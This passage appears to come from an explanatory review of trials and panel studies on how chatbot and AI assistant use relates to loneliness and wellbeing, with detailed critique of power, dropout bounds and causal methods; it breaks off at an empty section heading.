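A waiting list makes sense when people don't already have the thing they are waiting for. Many people now use AI assistants anyway, so a more natural comparison is to let one group carry on as usual. (Zhao and colleagues did the opposite and asked users to stop.)

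*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports a five-week trial run in the summer of 2024. One group used the internet and AI as they normally would. The other spent at least ten minutes a day on social or emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi, for instance about problems at work or in a relationship. The final analysis included 60 people in the usual-use group and 89 in the active group.

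The researchers deliberately favoured light users, and 62% of the usual-use group used the four assistants less than once a week. The trial therefore comes close to comparing daily emotional chats with hardly any AI use. If somebody repeated it with typical users today, the comparison group would probably chat far more, and the difference in use between the groups would be smaller. A trial that compares a chatbot with usual use needs to record what that use was, because readers can't interpret the result without it.

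Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the active group than in the usual-use group, but dependence did not differ significantly between them. The 33 points are hard to interpret because the analysis appears to average each person's percentage change on a five-point scale. If one person goes from 1 to 2 and another goes from 2 to 1, the group's average score stays the same, but the average percentage change is +25%. That may be why attachment also appeared to rise by 28% in the usual-use group, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

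The groups also rated different things. The active group rated their assigned assistant, while the others rated AI agents in general. It is easier to grow attached to a particular assistant, such as Pi, than to AI agents as a whole. The active group also began less satisfied than the usual-use group, perhaps because some of them hardly knew the assistant they were rating, so their satisfaction had more room to rise.

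The final survey provides firmer evidence of attachment. In the active group, 40% agreed that they felt attached to their AI. The active group also agreed more strongly than the usual-use group that they had developed an emotional attachment, and this difference held after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Neither group tended to say that AI had replaced time with friends and family.

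Chandra and colleagues calculated that they needed 64 people per group to detect a medium effect (0.5 SD by convention). This matches the formula, since 2.8 × √(2/64) is about 0.5. With groups of 60 and 89, the trial could detect effects of about 0.47 SD or larger, so the null result on dependence is weak evidence that there was no effect. A quarter of participants also dropped out. The trial can't show whether emotional chats make people lonelier, because the researchers measured loneliness only at recruitment.

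### Advice or a chat about hobbies

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a much larger trial at the UK AI Security Institute, with 2,302 UK adults. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The comparison group talked to the same model about their hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the hobby group, 60% said the same, since GPT-4o gives advice even about hobbies. Right after the conversation, wellbeing was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than in the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined score. At the follow-up it was lower by only 0.02 (95% interval for the difference, −0.07 to 0.04).

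Multiplying the full width of a published interval by about 0.7 gives a quick estimate of the smallest effect a trial could detect. Here that is 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.08, so the trial could detect a small difference between the two kinds of conversation.

Comparing the two groups can't on its own support the full title's claim that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", because both groups talked to an AI. Luettgau and colleagues report that wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that one conversation has no lasting effect on the average person. But, like the MIT and OpenAI trial, this one had no group without a chatbot to confirm that. The early dip is also only relative to people who had just enjoyed talking about their hobbies.

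People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who didn't, and this was equally true in the hobby group. But people chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, and those with the energy to act on a chatbot's suggestion about jogging may already have been improving.

Luettgau and colleagues also counted people who crossed a recognised threshold for depression or anxiety, or whose symptoms clearly worsened. About 6–8% did so in each condition. These counts are more informative than the diverging trend lines in the Oxford trial. If the nine conditions were equal in size, the hobby group had only about 256 people, and the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about five percentage points or more, for instance from 7% to 12%.

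The table lists each comparator with the question it can answer and the main reason for caution.

| Comparator | Trial | Question answered | Main bias or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word games | Guingrich and Graziano | Does a companion chatbot affect people differently from a daily puzzle? | Games may have social effects too |
| Texting a stranger | UBC | Does a chatbot reduce loneliness as much as a new human contact? | Few people have a willing stranger available |
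| One-sentence journal | UBC | Does chatting do more than a brief daily note? | Chatting takes more time and attention |
| Waiting list | Cachia and colleagues; Therabot | Are people better off with the app now than waiting for it? | Expectation and waiting both inflate benefits |
| Usual use | Chandra and colleagues | What happens when people add daily emotional chats? | Usual use varies and changes over time |
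| Hobby chat with the same AI | Luettgau and colleagues | Does it matter whether people discuss problems or hobbies? | Effects common to both chats cancel out |

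## The Stanford trial: two weeks without AI assistants

In the summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT daily. They paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks, while the rest gave up assistants for one day. The participants had settled into their own ways of using ChatGPT before the trial, so it removed ordinary use, whereas most trials of AI assistants impose an artificial version of it by giving people an assistant to chat with.

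*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports the reasons that Dora Zhao, the study's lead author, gave for this design. The team had previously studied AI companions, but nobody had settled whether more mundane uses of assistants affect wellbeing. Assistants were already common when planning began, so the team wanted to study sustained use instead of adoption.

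### The Facebook and Instagram trials

Economists had already used this design, which they call deactivation, to study social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such trials, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users recruited before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week.

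Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram effect was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing the 61 outcomes in their plan.

Smaller trials had found larger effects. Allcott and colleagues list seven, including a 2020 Facebook trial by two of the same lead researchers that randomised 2,897 people. The weighted average of the seven estimates is 0.11 SD, nearly double the later Facebook result. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a trial of 140 people. Small trials give imprecise results, and striking results are probably easier to publish, so a first estimate from a few hundred people is more likely to shrink than to grow in a repeat trial.

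The researchers also tracked some participants' phone use. People who gave up Instagram shifted all the time they saved to other apps, and people who gave up Facebook shifted about three-quarters of it. The 2020 trial had relied on self-reports, which suggested that more of the time went to life offline. Zhao and colleagues also relied on self-reports of socialising.

### Who would give up AI for $40 a week

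Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant, spend at least 15 minutes a day on it and have used it for at least a month. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Their main browser had to be Chrome, because a Chrome extension enforced the break. The researchers invited 1,250 people who met the criteria, and 625 ended up in the trial.

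The paper doesn't make clear how many people the payment condition excluded. A freelance programmer who would lose a day's work each week probably wouldn't stop for $40, and neither would someone who talks to ChatGPT every night and can't face going without it. The offer would appeal more to people who could easily manage without AI or who already meant to cut down. The effect on the excluded people could be larger or smaller than the effect on participants. Without an assistant, the programmer might spend all day asking colleagues for help, or might work alone until midnight.

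Participants used ChatGPT much as most people do. About 85% said they used it mainly for productivity, and Dolan reports that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past chats.

The researchers grouped participants by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomised within those groups. This put 306 people in the two-week group and 319 in the one-day group. People in the two-week group would each get an $80 bonus for abstaining throughout, and those in the one-day group would get $5.71, which is the same daily rate. The extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those started on a phone.

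The comparison group took a one-day break from AI, although a group with no break would give a slightly larger contrast. With the short break, everyone knows they are in a study about giving up AI, which makes it harder to guess what the researchers hope to find. The break was also meant to attract the same kind of person to both groups and keep dropout equal, but one group still lost more people than the other.

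### Less lonely, but no happier

After two weeks, people in the two-week group were 0.10 SD less lonely than those in the one-day group. They also reported seeing more people in person and spending more time socialising. The groups didn't differ significantly in mood or general wellbeing.

In written comments, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical requests like these keep people in touch, and that an assistant removes the need to make them. An exploratory analysis found that changes in socialising may help explain the fall in loneliness. But the researchers didn't randomise socialising itself, so something else could have changed both.

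People felt less lonely but no happier, possibly because they gained some company but spent their evenings on chores that ChatGPT used to do.

The effect is small for a trial of this size. The team set the sample size at 625 to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the effect they found. Their analysis was more precise than that target suggests because it adjusted for starting scores and used every survey. A *p*-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.046 SD, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD (negative numbers mean less lonely). By the usual formula, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.046, or 0.13 SD.

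If the true effect is 0.10 SD, the trial had only a slightly better than even chance of finding it significant. When a trial has a low chance of detecting the true effect, its significant estimates tend to be too large. For example, if the true effect were 0.05 SD, an estimate would still have to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be nearly double the true effect or more.

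The analysis also departed from the registered plan, which was to compare final scores after adjusting for starting scores. Instead, the main analysis was a mixed model that also used the surveys taken during the break and adjusted for demographic traits. This is a reasonable choice, but with a *p*-value of 0.03, switching between two reasonable analyses can determine whether a result is significant. Zhao and colleagues disclose the change and report that an analysis close to the planned one gave estimates similar in size and direction. The change is therefore unlikely to have created the effect, though a similar estimate could still fall short of significance.

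Loneliness was also one of four primary outcomes, along with emotional state, general wellbeing and the satisfaction of basic psychological needs. If the break had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one had a *p*-value below 0.05. The increase in socialising makes chance a less likely explanation, because one would expect it if the fall in loneliness were real.

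### Two weeks after the break

Participants could use AI again after the break, and 442 answered another survey two weeks later. The two-week group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group in that survey (*p* = 0.02). The confidence interval is wide, from about −0.29 to −0.03 SD, so this is not evidence that the effect grew.

It also isn't clear that the benefit outlasted the break from AI, because people didn't fully go back to their old habits. The 172 people in the two-week group who shared their usage records used ChatGPT less in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it. They may have been less lonely because they had revived some friendships, or because they were still using less AI. The drop in use could be seasonal, since it was measured by comparing one group with itself over time, and the trial ran from May to July, when many people have less to do at work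 or college.

The two-week group also scored higher at the follow-up on feeling competent and on feeling in charge of their own lives, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects may take longer to develop. People may instead have felt more in control because they had just got their assistant back.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. The researchers interpret the first result as a sign that AI's effect may change as it becomes part of everyday life. That is plausible, but early adopters differ from later ones in many ways. For example, they may be more likely to work in technology and have colleagues nearby who can answer the questions they would otherwise ask ChatGPT.

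The null result for minutes of use is weak evidence that heavy and light users respond alike. When researchers split a trial into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves' effects is about twice that of the overall effect. Here that would be 0.09 SD, so the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 SD or more between heavy and light users. If giving up AI reduced loneliness by 0.15 SD in heavy users and 0.05 SD in light users, a trial of this size would usually miss the difference.

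### The effect of actually abstaining

The 0.10 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who were supposed to abstain but didn't. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the trial, 214 (81%) abstained throughout. The complier effect, the effect on people who abstained because of their assignment, is

effect of assignment / difference in the share who abstained for two weeks = −0.099 / 0.81 ≈ −0.12 SD

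If assignment had no effect on the 19% who kept using AI, the whole difference between the groups must have come from the other 81%. Dividing the average effect by 0.81 then gives the larger effect on that 81%. The division doesn't make the finding any more certain, because it increases the standard error by the same factor.

This estimate requires several assumptions. The groups must have been comparable at the start, which randomisation ensures, and must have stayed comparable despite dropout, which is much less certain. The estimate also assumes that nobody in the one-day group abstained for two weeks. That seems safe for people who used ChatGPT every day, and even if 5% had done so, the estimate would only change to −0.099 / 0.76, or −0.13 SD. Finally, it assumes that nobody would take a long break if asked for a short one but refuse if asked for a long one.

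Assignment must also affect loneliness only by getting people to abstain for the full two weeks, which isn't true for anyone who abstained for part of the time. A participant who avoided AI for 13 days and then asked ChatGPT one question counts as having failed, just like someone who never stopped, although he got nearly all of any benefit. If the 49 people who broke the rules abstained for half the time on average, the group abstained for about 91% of the time. Assuming the effect is proportional to time, a full break would then reduce loneliness by 0.099 / 0.91, or 0.11 SD.

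Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring adherence by degree. For each person they calculated

*D* = 1 − *U* / *Ū*

where *U* is the share of days on which that person used the platform, and *Ū* is the average share in the comparison group. Someone who never logs in has a *D* of 1, and someone who logs in as often as the comparison group has a *D* of 0. The comparison group used Facebook on about 90% of days, so a participant who used it on 18% of days would have a *D* of 0.8. The Stanford researchers recorded when each person first broke the rules, so they could make a rougher version of the same calculation.

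The 81% adherence rate also covers only those who finished. If all 43 people who dropped out of the two-week group went back to using AI, adherence among the 306 people assigned would be 214 / 306, or 70%, and the complier effect would be −0.14 SD. If all 43 abstained, adherence would be 84% and the effect would be −0.12 SD.

The complier effect therefore stays between about −0.11 and −0.14 SD under these assumptions about adherence. Chance adds far more uncertainty than the adherence assumptions do, and dropout could matter even more.

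### Unequal dropout

The trial lost 20% of its participants, as the researchers had expected. In the two-week group 85.9% finished, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The most likely reason is that people in the two-week group could still earn an $80 bonus, while people in the one-day group had little left to earn after the first day except the fees for filling in surveys. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, the gap between groups was only about two percentage points.

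Dropout on this scale could create a false effect. Suppose giving up AI does nothing, but many people in the one-day group stopped answering because they were out with friends and $5.71 wasn't worth the trouble, while equally sociable people in the two-week group kept answering for the $80. The remaining members of the one-day group would then be lonelier on average than the two-week group, and the two-week break would seem to have helped. If lonely people quit the one-day group instead, the true benefit would be larger than the estimate.

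Trimming bounds, also called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, estimate how much this difference in dropout could distort the results. If the two-week group had finished at the same rate as the one-day group, about 227 of its 306 members would have completed the final survey, but 263 did. So about 36 people, or 13.5% of those who finished, seem to have stayed only because they were in the two-week group. A fair comparison would leave them out, because they have no counterparts among the one-day group's finishers, but nobody knows who they are.

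The method therefore tries the two extremes. Removing the loneliest 13.5% of finishers from the two-week group makes the break look as beneficial as possible, and removing the least lonely 13.5% makes it look as harmful as possible. If scores follow a bell curve, removing a share *q* from one end moves the average by

φ(*z*) / (1 − *q*)

The average moves by φ(*z*) / (1 − *q*) SDs, where *z* is the cut-off point and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve there. With *q* at 0.135, *z* is 1.10 and φ(*z*) is 0.217, so the average moves by 0.217 / 0.865, or 0.25 SD. The effect of the break could then be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15 SD, even before allowing for chance. This alone means the trial can't rule out that the break made people lonelier.

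*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) notes that basic bounds can be very wide. Information collected before the trial, such as starting loneliness scores, can narrow them. The researcher removes the loneliest people within each group that started with the same score, rather than the loneliest people overall. Final scores vary much less within such a group, so removing people shifts the average less. If starting and final scores correlate at *r*, the shift is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²).

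| Correlation between starting and final loneliness | Largest shift | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores not used | 0.25 SD | −0.35 to +0.15 SD |
| 0.8 | 0.15 SD | −0.25 to +0.05 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.11 SD | −0.21 to +0.01 SD |

The precision of the published result suggests a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9. The range would then still include zero, but only just.

These extremes are unlikely, because all of the extra people would have to be at one end of the scale. Dropout probably didn't create the whole effect. The extra people make up 13.5% of the group, so they would need to be 0.73 SD (0.099 / 0.135) less lonely than the other finishers, beyond any difference in their starting scores. That is a large gap for people who differ from the others mainly in having wanted the $80. But dropout could easily have made a non-significant result significant. A shift of only 0.01 SD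 would be enough, and for that the extra people would need to be just 0.07 SD less lonely.

*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the bounds apply only to people who would finish in either group, and that they assume assignment changes everyone's willingness to finish in the same direction. In this trial, everyone who would finish after a one-day break must also be willing to finish after a two-week break. The $80 makes this true of most people, but someone who would have finished in the one-day group might find the second week without ChatGPT unbearable and quit. If there were many such people, the true effect could lie outside the bounds.

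Other trials show that whether a result holds up under uneven dropout depends partly on the size of the effect. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on people working with AI, had even more uneven dropout and had to trim 24% of one group on one task and 29% on another. On the first task the estimate was −4.96, with bounds from −7.01 to −3.34, so the direction of the effect was clear. On the second it was +0.77, with bounds from −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could have gone in either direction. Small effects are vulnerable even when dropout is nearly equal. A gap of two percentage points in dropout, like the one in the Facebook trial, can move an average by about 0.05 SD, which is close to the whole Facebook effect. Allcott and colleagues' bounds excluded zero for the Facebook index but not for the Instagram one.

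Zhao and colleagues corrected for dropout in two ways. Their main analysis used full-information maximum likelihood, which includes everyone and uses whatever answers they gave before leaving. Their second analysis gave finishers more weight the less likely they had been to finish. For example, if only half of the light users under 25 finished, each one who did would count twice, to stand in for someone who left. Both analyses gave similar results.

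But both assume that people who left would have scored like people with similar recorded answers who stayed. The surveys during the break help because they can show that someone was becoming lonelier before leaving. They can't help if someone stops answering because they have just made new friends and their earlier answers showed no sign of it. Trimming bounds allow for such cases, which is why they are so much wider.

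### Expectations, money and hidden use

Participants knew whether they were avoiding AI. The one-day break disguised the study's purpose at the start, but by the second week the one-day group was using ChatGPT again while the two-week group was not. Both groups also kept answering questions about how many people they had met. Someone who has to report on their social life again after ten days without AI may conclude that the break is supposed to improve it, then remember more conversations or deliberately have more.

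The lack of any change in mood is some evidence against this. People who wanted to please the researchers could also have said they felt happier, and reporting a better mood is easier than inventing a lunch with a colleague. But participants may have guessed that the study was mainly about their social lives, in which case the bias would appear in exactly the outcomes that changed. Phone location data or call records from some participants would be better evidence.

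The difference in pay could also have had its own effect. An extra $74 might cover a couple of dinners with friends, although it seems unlikely to make anyone much less lonely. The estimated effect of the break from AI would include any effect of the money, and dividing by adherence would make that error slightly larger.

Some people probably used AI without the researchers noticing. The extension could detect messages to ChatGPT from any device, but it could block other assistants only in Chrome. If someone opened Gemini or Claude on their phone, the researchers would have known only if the person admitted it, and participants with an $80 bonus at stake had a reason to hide it. If 20 of the 214 people who seemed to abstain were secretly using another app, real adherence would be 74%, and the complier effect would be −0.13 SD instead of −0.12. So hidden use, if anything, makes the effect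 of the break look too small.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues report that they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the money and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The main finding is also probably not one that OpenAI would have wanted.

### Is stopping the reverse of starting?

Even if giving up AI for two weeks makes people 0.10 SD less lonely, taking it up may not make them 0.10 SD lonelier, though there is some evidence that the two effects go in opposite directions. In the trial of 12,365 people that Fortune describes, the researchers asked half to have personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who chatted enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier than the comparison group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends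 and family.

However, one trial added personal conversations that people might never have had otherwise, while the Stanford trial removed mostly practical use. The chatting group also became less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed, while the Stanford trial found no significant change in mood or wellbeing. Their agreement on loneliness is encouraging, but the causes could differ. Half an hour of confiding in a chatbot may replace a phone call to a friend, whereas asking it for a recipe may replace a quick question to a parent.

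Social media provides a closer comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite research finding that Facebook's arrival at US colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. In their own trial, giving up Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 SD. The similarity in size may be partly a coincidence, because early Facebook had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users, and the first study covered only students.

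A temporary break also differs from giving up AI for good. Someone who knows they can use ChatGPT again in two weeks can put off rewriting a CV or planning a holiday until then. With no end date, they would have to do these jobs alone or find someone to help, and friends might tire of frequent requests. The effect on loneliness could grow as people get back into the habit of asking each other for help, or fade as they get used to managing alone.

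The participants also gave up AI while almost everybody around them kept it. If a participant asks her brother how to fix a leaking tap, she gets a conversation with him, but he may be reading her ChatGPT's answer. If he had given up AI too, he might have come round to look at the tap, or he might have just told her to call a plumber. A trial that takes assistants away from scattered individuals can't show how people would help each other if they all gave up AI. To find out, researchers would have to randomise whole families, workplaces or student halls.

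## Following users for a year

Trials so far have followed people for about two months at most, so they could easily miss an effect that builds up slowly. Suppose an assistant makes people 0.01 SD lonelier every month. After one month, a trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably. After a year the difference would be 0.12 SD, and about 1,100 people per group would be enough.

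A year is also long enough for novelty to wear off and habits to form. In the Oxford trial, participants' liking for the warm AI fell over 20 sessions, and nobody knows where it would have settled. Someone who asks ChatGPT for every recipe in March may do it without thinking by December, or may have gone back to a cookbook. Friends can also be slow to react, and one who gets fewer calls may keep sending invitations for months before giving up.

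Two studies have followed people for a year. Neither was randomised, so both had to use statistics to separate the effects of chatbots from those of everything else in people's lives.

### Four surveys, four months apart

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. The details below come from *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). The 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and 979 (46%) completed all four surveys. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26–30% said they had.

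People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, as measured by a single question. People who felt more isolated also tended to use chatbots more four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

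### Comparing people with themselves

These findings concern change within a person, that is, whether someone who chats more than usual later feels lonelier than usual. The traditional tool for studying this is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts loneliness at one survey from loneliness and chatbot use at the survey before. Mund, Johnson and Nestler (2021), in *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, explain that this model assumes everyone varies around the same average. If some people are always lonelier and always chat more, the model's estimate of the effect of chatting includes part of that lasting difference. Long-standing loneliness could create the same kind of false effect in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

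A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's own average for chatbot use and for loneliness. It then works only with deviations from those averages. If *U* is the deviation in use and *L* the deviation in loneliness, the model estimates

*L*ₜ = *aL*ₜ₋₁ + *cU*ₜ₋₁ + error

where *t* is one survey and *t* − 1 the survey before. The coefficient *a* shows how far a lonely spell carries over, and *c* shows whether unusually high use comes before unusual loneliness. A second equation swaps the two variables to estimate the reverse path.

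Take an invented woman who chats more around the third survey:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats a week | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Deviation | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 | |
| Loneliness | 40 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 41 |
| Deviation | −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | |

Her use is high at survey 3 and her loneliness is high at survey 4, so her data raise the estimate of *c*. A man who chats 20 times a week and scores 55 on loneliness at every survey has no deviations, so his data provide no information about *c*, although he is both the heavier user and the lonelier person. The woman's first three loneliness deviations are negative only because her fourth score is high. Four surveys give only a rough estimate of a person's average, so the model treats that average as an unknown.

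The method removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant and has a constant effect, such as temperament or childhood, even if nobody measured it. It doesn't remove the influence of things that change, such as losing a job in spring, which might immediately increase someone's chatbot use and leave them lonelier by autumn.

Folk and Dunn therefore asked about major events, including moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that break-ups tended to come before a drop in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use. Break-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between the two, but a worsening illness still could. For this reason, Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral".

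### Why the choice of questionnaire mattered

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change more easily than people's stable view of their social lives. This fits how the statistical models work, because they have little change to analyse when a measure is stable. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, for example, stable differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in adolescents' scores, leaving only a third for analysing change.

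A broad measure can also dilute an effect. If chatbot use raises the answer to one question by 0.2 points and doesn't change the answers to the other nine, the average of all ten rises by 0.02.

Another possible explanation is that a single question is noisy, and adjusting for noisy answers can create a false effect. Suppose chatbot use has no effect on loneliness, but both rise in bad months, so that a person's deviations from their usual levels of the two correlate at 0.2. Suppose also that loneliness carries over to the next survey at 0.3. If half the variation in answers to the single question is noise, chatbot use will appear to increase loneliness by about 0.02 SD. With a longer questionnaire in which only a fifth of the variation is noise, the false effect is 0.01 SD. The single question, which was the measure that showed harm, was therefore probably more vulnerable to this error.

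Chance may also have played a part. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The path from loneliness to chatbot use appeared on both measures, so it is better supported than the path from chatbot use to loneliness.

According to *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year*, within-person models can also be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys, and its within-person model failed to converge, meaning that the software could not find a solution. The researchers used the traditional model instead and found that feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness at the next survey, but also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

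### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied a more specialised group. They surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. After an average of 362 days, 439 of them (37.1%) answered again. Participants had used the app for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year, so the study describes established users and leaves out people who quit within the first month.

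Among the 331 users who were still using chatbots, the number who described their relationship with their character in companionable terms rose from 173 to 217. People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it, and those who continued confided in it more and used it more for company.

The researchers measured intensity with seven questions covering daily minutes, the number of characters people confided in, and how sorry they would be to lose them. Wellbeing was the average of people's answers to six questions on life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. After adjustment for wellbeing and intensity at the first survey, people who were one SD higher in intensity at the second survey were 0.08 SD lower in wellbeing (95% interval −0.14 to −0.01).

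Both of those second measurements come from the same survey, so the order of events is unknown. Someone who feels low that month may open the app more often. The researchers simulated use at points between the surveys by mixing each person's first and second scores. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave the first score more weight, which would also happen if low mood were increasing current use.

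Intensity at the first survey does come before wellbeing at the second. Zhang and colleagues estimate a direct association of −0.03 SD, which was not significant, and an indirect one of −0.03 SD through continued use, for a total of about −0.06 SD. Imperfect measurement could explain much of this. In the earlier example of a trial with no effect, noise alone produced 0.037 SD at a reliability of 0.88, the same as this wellbeing scale's.

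*Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes that the within-person model needs at least three surveys. Three surveys yield 21 variances and covariances of use and wellbeing, just enough to estimate the model's 20 unknowns. Two yield only 10, and the model then has 13 unknowns. Lasting differences between heavy and light users therefore remain a possible explanation for Zhang and colleagues' results.

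The paper also proposes that chatbots displace human company. People one SD higher in intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and people who spent one SD more time with others were 0.14 SD higher in wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of −0.02 SD. Time with others therefore explains only about 30% of the total association, although the paper's summary describes it as the main explanation for the lower wellbeing. The remaining −0.06 SD isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

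The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. The question also covered time with colleagues, so a user who switched to working from home would report less company and perhaps more time on the app, even if using the app hadn't replaced time with other people.

### Correcting for the people who left

Zhang and colleagues had recruited their participants through Prolific, but 59.5% had since left the site. Of the roughly 478 who remained, 439 (92%) answered. The response was similar in an earlier study, *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific* (2019), where 262 of the 331 participants were still on the site after a year and 254 of those answered. Better reminders or higher pay could have added at most about 39 people to Zhang and colleagues' follow-up. They would have needed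 contact details to reach the people who had left Prolific, but they didn't collect any, in keeping with the site's policies.

Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing at the first survey were less likely to return for the second. Each extra standard deviation of intensity of use reduced the odds of returning by 37%, so the study lost more of the heavy users it most needed. Each extra standard deviation of wellbeing reduced the odds by 27%. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of this apparent fall comes from happier people leaving the study, since the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned.

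Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman. It starts by predicting each person's chance of returning from what the first survey recorded. Someone with a 20% chance who returns anyway probably has hidden reasons for doing so, such as plenty of spare time. Someone with an 80% chance doesn't need them. If *z* is the point on a bell curve that matches a person's chance of returning, the average strength of these hidden reasons among people who return is

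λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*)

where φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the chance of returning. For the first person λ is 0.28 / 0.20, or 1.40, and for the second it is 0.28 / 0.80, or 0.35. The researchers then add λ to the main analysis. If the hidden reasons for returning also go with higher or lower wellbeing, λ should absorb the difference.

This works only if the unmeasured reasons for returning and the unmeasured influences on wellbeing jointly follow a normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no other link to their wellbeing. Otherwise λ mostly repeats information that is already in the analysis. The best candidate here is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But people who have done thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or stuck at home, and either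 could affect their wellbeing.

In the wellbeing analysis the coefficient for λ was 0.01, so correcting for dropout barely changed the results. Dropout may have caused little bias, or the correction may have failed to detect it. If some people recovered from a bad year, found work and gave up both Character.AI and paid surveys, nothing in the first survey would show it, and λ would capture it only if the correction's assumptions held. Trimming bounds make weaker assumptions, but they can't be used here because they need randomised groups.

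### Counting people who quit as zero

Of the 439 people who returned for the second survey, 108 had stopped using the AI. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, scoring their intensity, companionship and self-disclosure at that survey as zero, and then repeated the analysis without them. The table shows the association between each kind of use and wellbeing at the second survey, in standard deviations.

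| Use at the second survey | Quitters as zero | Quitters left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.12 |

Including people who had quit made the slope between use and wellbeing shallower. If heavier use simply lowered wellbeing, those people should have been doing especially well, and the slope should have stayed much the same. Some may have quit because they were struggling, or quitting may not have improved their wellbeing as much as the slope among continuing users would predict.

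The zeros also change what the scores measure. The self-disclosure scale runs from 1 to 7 and continuing users averaged about 4.9, so a zero is an extreme score. Judging by the published averages and spreads, about two-thirds of the variation in the recoded scale comes from the gap between people who quit and people who didn't. The researchers built the intensity scale from standardised answers, on which a typical user scores about zero. If they entered the zeros after standardising, quitters would look like average users.

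It would be clearer to estimate how quitters compare with continuing users separately from how wellbeing varies with use among those who continue. Researchers should also ask quitters what, if anything, they switched to. Zhang and colleagues describe the 108 quitters in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. Someone who moved the same conversations to ChatGPT fits only the first description.

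### What else happens in a year

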